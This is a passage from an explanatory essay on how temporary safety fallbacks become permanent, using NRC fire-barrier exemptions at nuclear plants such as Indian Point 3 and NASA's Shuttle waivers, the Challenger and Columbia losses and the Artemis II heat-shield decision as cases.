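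The GAO recommended that the NRC define how long a temporary measure could last and set deadlines for ending those that exceeded the limit. The NRC replied in April 2009 that adequate measures gave comparable protection "regardless of how long" plants used them, and it considered the recommendation closed. But if a patrol protected cables as well as a barrier did, the NRC would have had no reason to require the barrier. One of its commissioners had said in 2007 that temporary measures were not the safest way to deal with the problem.

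The NRC completed a database of exemptions in December 2009 and began to count temporary measures that had lasted more than 18 months. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reports that the number of plant areas with such measures rose during the second half of 2011. NRC officials thought operators were using them while they worked on the short-circuit problem, but had not checked. The NRC does not seem to have set a time limit on temporary measures since.

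### The Indian Point exemption

Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City, had relied on Hemyc fire wrap since at least 1987. In June 2006 its owner, Entergy, told the NRC that the wrap did not meet the one-hour requirement and that Entergy had started hourly patrols. In July it asked for an exemption that would require only 30 minutes of fire resistance in two areas. In August 2007 it concluded that it could not guarantee 30 minutes in one of them, and asked for 24 minutes there instead. The NRC granted the exemption on 28 September 2007.

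The required time fell twice, each time to what the existing material could achieve, but that does not prove that 24 minutes was too short. The NRC reasoned that the areas contained few things that could start a fire, the cables had flame-retardant jackets, and detectors and suppression systems would keep any fire small. The agency was not generally lenient with this reactor. Its staff had recommended granting only 8 of the 26 exemptions requested after the 1980 rules took effect.

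Ulrich Witte, an engineer who had been responsible for fire safety at another nuclear plant, called the 24 minutes "entirely unrealistic". He also objected that the NRC was using the low chance of a fire to excuse weak protection if one occurred. This objection is only partly convincing, since risk depends on both the chance of a fire and the protection against it. But the 1980 rules required several layers of protection because any estimate of that chance might be wrong, and the exemption weakened one layer because the others were in place.

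The public had no chance to comment beforehand. The NRC published its environmental assessment on the day it granted the exemption, 15 months after Entergy reported the problem. Richard Brodsky, a New York state legislator, and local groups asked the agency to reopen the decision. It refused, and they sued.

The challengers won a limited victory in the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. In *Brodsky v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n*, Raggi (2013) wrote for the court that the NRC had given no reason for excluding the public. The court told the agency to explain the exclusion or take some other step to resolve the issue. It rejected the challenges to the exemption itself and made no general rule about public participation.

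The NRC invited comments between April and June 2013, considered them, and left the exemption unchanged. Brodsky then argued that the agency had ignored the risk of a terrorist attack. In June 2016 the Second Circuit rejected this argument too, in *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, because he had raised the issue too late and the agency had considered it anyway.

The case took more than eight years and did not change the fire barrier. Courts usually ask whether an agency followed proper procedure and gave adequate reasons, and leave the engineering to the agency. An earlier comment period would at least have let Witte challenge the 24-minute figure before the NRC committed itself. The exemption had no expiry date, and the reactor closed in April 2021.

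### The move to NFPA 805

By 2004 the NRC had concluded that exemptions were taking up too much of its own time and the industry's. That year it gave plants an alternative to the 1980 rules, based on NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. Engineers using the standard model how a fire might spread through each area, calculate the probability that it would damage the core, and concentrate protection where the risk is highest. A barrier that withstands fire for 24 minutes might be enough in a nearly empty room, while a crowded cable room might need more protection than the old rules required.

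Two sites with four reactors in total tried the new approach first, starting in 2005 and finishing in 2010. One plant switching to it built a separate facility where staff could shut down the reactors if a fire damaged the main circuits. The plant's operators expected the changes to end its long-term fire watches. Another plant kept its degraded wrap but added detectors sensitive enough to detect an overheating cable before it smoked. Operators of one site with two reactors expected to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions.

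Some of these improvements were physical, but others were only calculations. If a plant can calculate that a missing barrier adds little risk, it complies without installing anything. Critics told the GAO that such calculations are hard for a regulator to review and enforce. There had also been few serious fires to learn from, so the models relied heavily on assumptions. Operators, by contrast, complained that the NRC's guidance assumed unrealistically destructive fires and could force them to spend millions of dollars for little benefit.

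The NRC considered making NFPA 805 compulsory but doubted it could show that the safety improvement would justify doing so. It already regarded plants that met the old rules as safe, even if they relied on exemptions. Operators of 46 reactors committed to the new standard, and 43 of those reactors had amended licences by May 2019, according to the NRC. The agency has approved 27 fire programmes, some covering several reactors, and expects no more applications. Roughly half of American reactors therefore still follow the old rules, along with any exemptions they have.

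The agency now wants to use risk calculations more widely. In July 2026 it proposed 17 changes, including, according to Power Magazine, risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

### Why only some fallbacks had a clock

An airline with a broken radio knows how to meet the standard again, because the aircraft met it before the radio broke. Usually it needs only a spare part and a mechanic. The plants that used Thermo-Lag and Hemyc had never met the one-hour standard in those areas, though they thought they had. Some had to find a different material and prove that it worked, or reroute cables through a finished building. No plant could have done either in 72 hours, or known at the start how long it would take.

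The number of plants affected also made a strict deadline hard to enforce. When one reactor shuts down for a broken pump, others can supply the electricity. But the failed wraps were in many reactors, and closing them all on the same day might have caused power shortages, so operators could be fairly sure that the NRC would not order it.

Waiting was also cheap. At $50 an hour, one guard on duty day and night costs $438,000 a year. Operators at one reactor estimated that fire rules the NRC proposed in 2005 could cost them up to $12 million, enough to pay that guard for 27 years. An idle reactor, by contrast, can cost its owner more in a day than the guard does in a year, so a completion time gives the owner a strong reason to repair a pump quickly.

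When a completion time runs out, the licence already requires a shutdown, so an operator who keeps running is plainly violating it. But if a fire watch dragged on, the NRC had to notice, decide that the delay was unreasonable and start enforcement against a plant where nothing had gone wrong. Enforcement became harder to justify with each year that passed without an accident, as NASA also found with its Space Shuttle waivers.

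These differences explain why the NRC could not have copied the 72-hour limit, but they do not justify having no limit. It could have given each plant its own date, tied to a planned refuelling shutdown, and required published approval for any extension. It eventually set a deadline of November 2012 for plants still under the old rules to deal with the short-circuit problem. In a January 2012 survey covering 46 of the 57 reactors concerned, seven operators expected to miss the deadline. Most of the others expected to meet it, although the problem had gone unsolved for more than a decade.

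## The Space Shuttle: waivers that became routine

American nuclear plants used fire watches for years because nobody had set a date for ending them. NASA's waivers for the Space Shuttle had no expiry date either. By 2003 the agency had more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. It had also lost two Shuttles and 14 astronauts to problems that its managers had come to regard as acceptable.

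### The critical items list

NASA required most Shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely after a failure. This usually meant having a backup. Engineers worked out what would happen if each part failed, assuming the worst conditions, and put it in a category:

- Criticality 1: the failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle.
- Criticality 1R: the same could happen, but only if the backup failed too.
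- Criticality 2 and 2R: the failure would cost the mission, but not the crew or vehicle.
- Criticality 3: everything else.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the first of the two shuttle losses, reported that a Criticality 1 part did not meet the fail-safe requirement and so needed a waiver before it could fly. The part's entry on the critical items list included a "rationale for retention", which explained why NASA should keep the part as it was. Some fallback of this kind was unavoidable, since a spacecraft can't carry a backup for every part. But the waiver replaced the backup with an argument and did not necessarily add a compensating measure.

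### The waiver for the booster joint

The Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in sections. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between sections kept the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open instead of closing it, so the second ring could lose contact with the metal. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The manufacturer, Thiokol, doubted that the bending mattered, and the basic design did not change.

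In 1980 NASA classed the joint as 1R, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall changed the category to Criticality 1 in December 1982. NASA headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. The official who signed it denied any connection with that launch, but two others indicated that he had approved it so that the flight could go ahead.

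NASA had formally accepted the risk of flying with one seal, but managers who handled the waiver still believed that the second ring would nearly always work. Much of the paperwork still classified the joint as 1R, where the R stood for "redundant", and one tracking system listed it that way five weeks after the accident.

### Erosion and the launch constraint

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, which were only about 0.28 inches thick. When it did, NASA found a reason to continue each time:

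| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring | The review before the next flight did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Two joints had eroded rings | Thiokol calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
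| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had begun to erode | NASA blamed the leak test and raised its pressure |

The leak test was part of the problem. Technicians pumped air between the rings to check them, and NASA had raised the pressure so that the protective putty couldn't hide a leak. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between booster sections, but after the increase, more than half of flights did.

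The April 1985 damage was more than twice the maximum of 0.070 inches predicted in the latest analysis. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, therefore imposed a launch constraint. Under NASA's rules, the Shuttle could not fly again until somebody solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The rules also required Marshall to report the constraint to higher-level managers, but Marshall did not.

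In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although it had not yet fixed the joint. When the commission asked a Thiokol engineer why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, an entry Mulloy later called an error. He said he had waived the constraint for the next flight too, but the commission found no record of that waiver.

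That flight was Challenger, on 28 January. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C), and the previous coldest launch had been at 53°F. A booster joint must seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had tested how quickly a ring sprang back when the gap opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

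Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold the night before Challenger's launch, but managers rejected a delay. The managers had looked for a link with temperature only among the flights with damage, and found no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one, because all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. A joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

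### Vaughan's account and the rival reading

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next one seem less risky. But 24 safe flights are weak evidence of safety. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 38%. The Nimrod's operators gained false confidence from thirty years of flying in much the same way.

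In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan explains how conscientious people came to reason like this. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. She describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated many times:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a burned ring.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk may have increased.
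3. They review the evidence and run tests.
4. They officially accept the risk, because the damage is within a limit they consider safe.
5. The Shuttle flies.

If a shuttle returns safely despite damage, the flight becomes evidence for accepting the next departure from the requirement. Each step seems small because people measure it from the last accepted damage rather than from the original requirement of no damage. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, and adds that the organisation's structure hid information from the people at the top. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold was cut to one page for NASA's senior managers, with no reference to temperature.

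A competing interpretation is that managers knew the danger and took the risk to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the commission's finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". A briefing at headquarters the next month called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but still concluded that it was safe to fly. The commission also described "unrelenting pressure" to launch more often.

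Vaughan's account seems right for the early years, when most of the people involved believed their own safety margins. It is less convincing after July 1985, when Mulloy was repeatedly waiving a constraint that he had imposed himself. But even then, Boisjoly's memo asked for a team to fix the joint, not for an end to flights. Whether Vaughan is right affects the remedy, because punishment may deter a manager who knows he is gambling, but not one who thinks he is following the rules. Giving the decision to somebody outside the programme should help in both cases.

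### Foam strikes and Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and flew another 87 missions before it lost Columbia. This time the problem was insulating foam on the external fuel tank. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the Shuttle, but foam had been coming off since the earliest flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, over 22 years, managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue to handle after landing.

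In October 2002, foam hit one of the boosters. At the review for the next flight, managers restated their earlier reasons for accepting foam loss. That flight returned safely, and the review for Columbia did not discuss the October strike. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam hit the left wing. The manager who led the mission team then looked up the reasoning from the review that followed the October strike and called it "lousy".

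Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove without them that the Shuttle was in danger. They estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The board criticized NASA for reversing the burden of proof, which should require operators to show that a flight is safe. The commission had made the same criticism about Challenger.

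### The board's count of waivers

The board found 4,222 items in Criticality 1 or 1R on the critical items list. About three-quarters of these (3,233) had waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers (over 1,160) unreviewed for ten years. Reviewing every waiver once a year would have meant reviewing 62 a week.

One bad waiver can matter more than a thousand harmless ones, so the number of waivers does not measure risk. But a long list makes the bad one hard to find. NASA removed many waivers after the accident. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* quotes the programme's deputy manager, Wayne Hale, who expected the remaining waivers to keep attention on "our real problems".

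### An independent technical authority

After Challenger, the commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were checking. At Johnson Space Center, one official held four overlapping roles and was expected to assess his own activities independently.

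The board therefore recommended a technical authority that would own the Shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

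The board pointed to organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's reactor programme separates technical authority from the management of cost and schedule, and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, whose launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and customers also differed, so independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

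NASA carried out much of the recommendation. It set up a technical authority under its chief engineer before the Shuttle flew again in July 2005. It later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical staff who are funded separately from the programmes. These staff can object to a decision and appeal as far as NASA's administrator, who has the final say.

The 2005 flight also lost a large piece of foam. Before the next one, in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned more of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. The flight returned safely. The objectors could not stop the launch, so they had less power than the board had wanted. But Griffin had heard their objections when he accepted the risk,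 while the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger had not heard the objections to that flight.

A commentary published by SpaceRef argues that NASA may have been wrong to promise to meet all the board's conditions for returning to flight before its engineers had assessed them. It says NASA should first have compared the conditions with the other risks it was tracking. The warning is fair because a requirement that nobody has checked for feasibility is likely to need waivers.

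### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, the uncrewed flight of its Orion capsule around the Moon in 2022. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat, which should char and wear away gradually, but pieces broke off in more than 100 places. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* reports that the shield might not protect a crew from the heat and that the debris could damage the parachutes. NASA's inspector general said in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) that engineers were considering changes to either the shield or the re-entry path.

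NASA kept the heat shield it had already built for Artemis II and changed the re-entry path. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, heat produces gas inside the shield's Avcoat material. The gas escaped where the Avcoat was permeable, but elsewhere pressure built up and cracked it. A large contributor was the "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then descends. For Artemis II, NASA cut the re-entry distance from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I*.

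Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had specialised in heat shields, publicly opposed the flight. He argued that NASA could not predict how the cracks would grow and was repeating the reasoning behind both Shuttle accidents. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on an outside review of the problem and thought NASA understood it well enough to fly.

Four astronauts flew the mission and landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA's inspection found nine places where the shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*).

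The safe landing is weak evidence by itself, since the Shuttle also landed safely on its first 24 flights. The count is better evidence, because NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage. With the O-rings, the damage far exceeded the prediction and NASA kept flying. This time NASA also had a tested explanation and used it to change the flight. The decision was sounder than those that led to Challenger and Columbia, although one flight can't show how close the shield came to failing.

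In October, NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had "performed as expected". But after Artemis I, a NASA official had said that the agency did not expect any pieces to come off. If engineers compare the next shield with the damage in nine places on Artemis II rather than with that original expectation, their baseline will be the last accepted damage, as NASA's was with the O-rings. NASA plans to use a more uniformly permeable shield on later missions, which, if it works, would make the fallback unnecessary.
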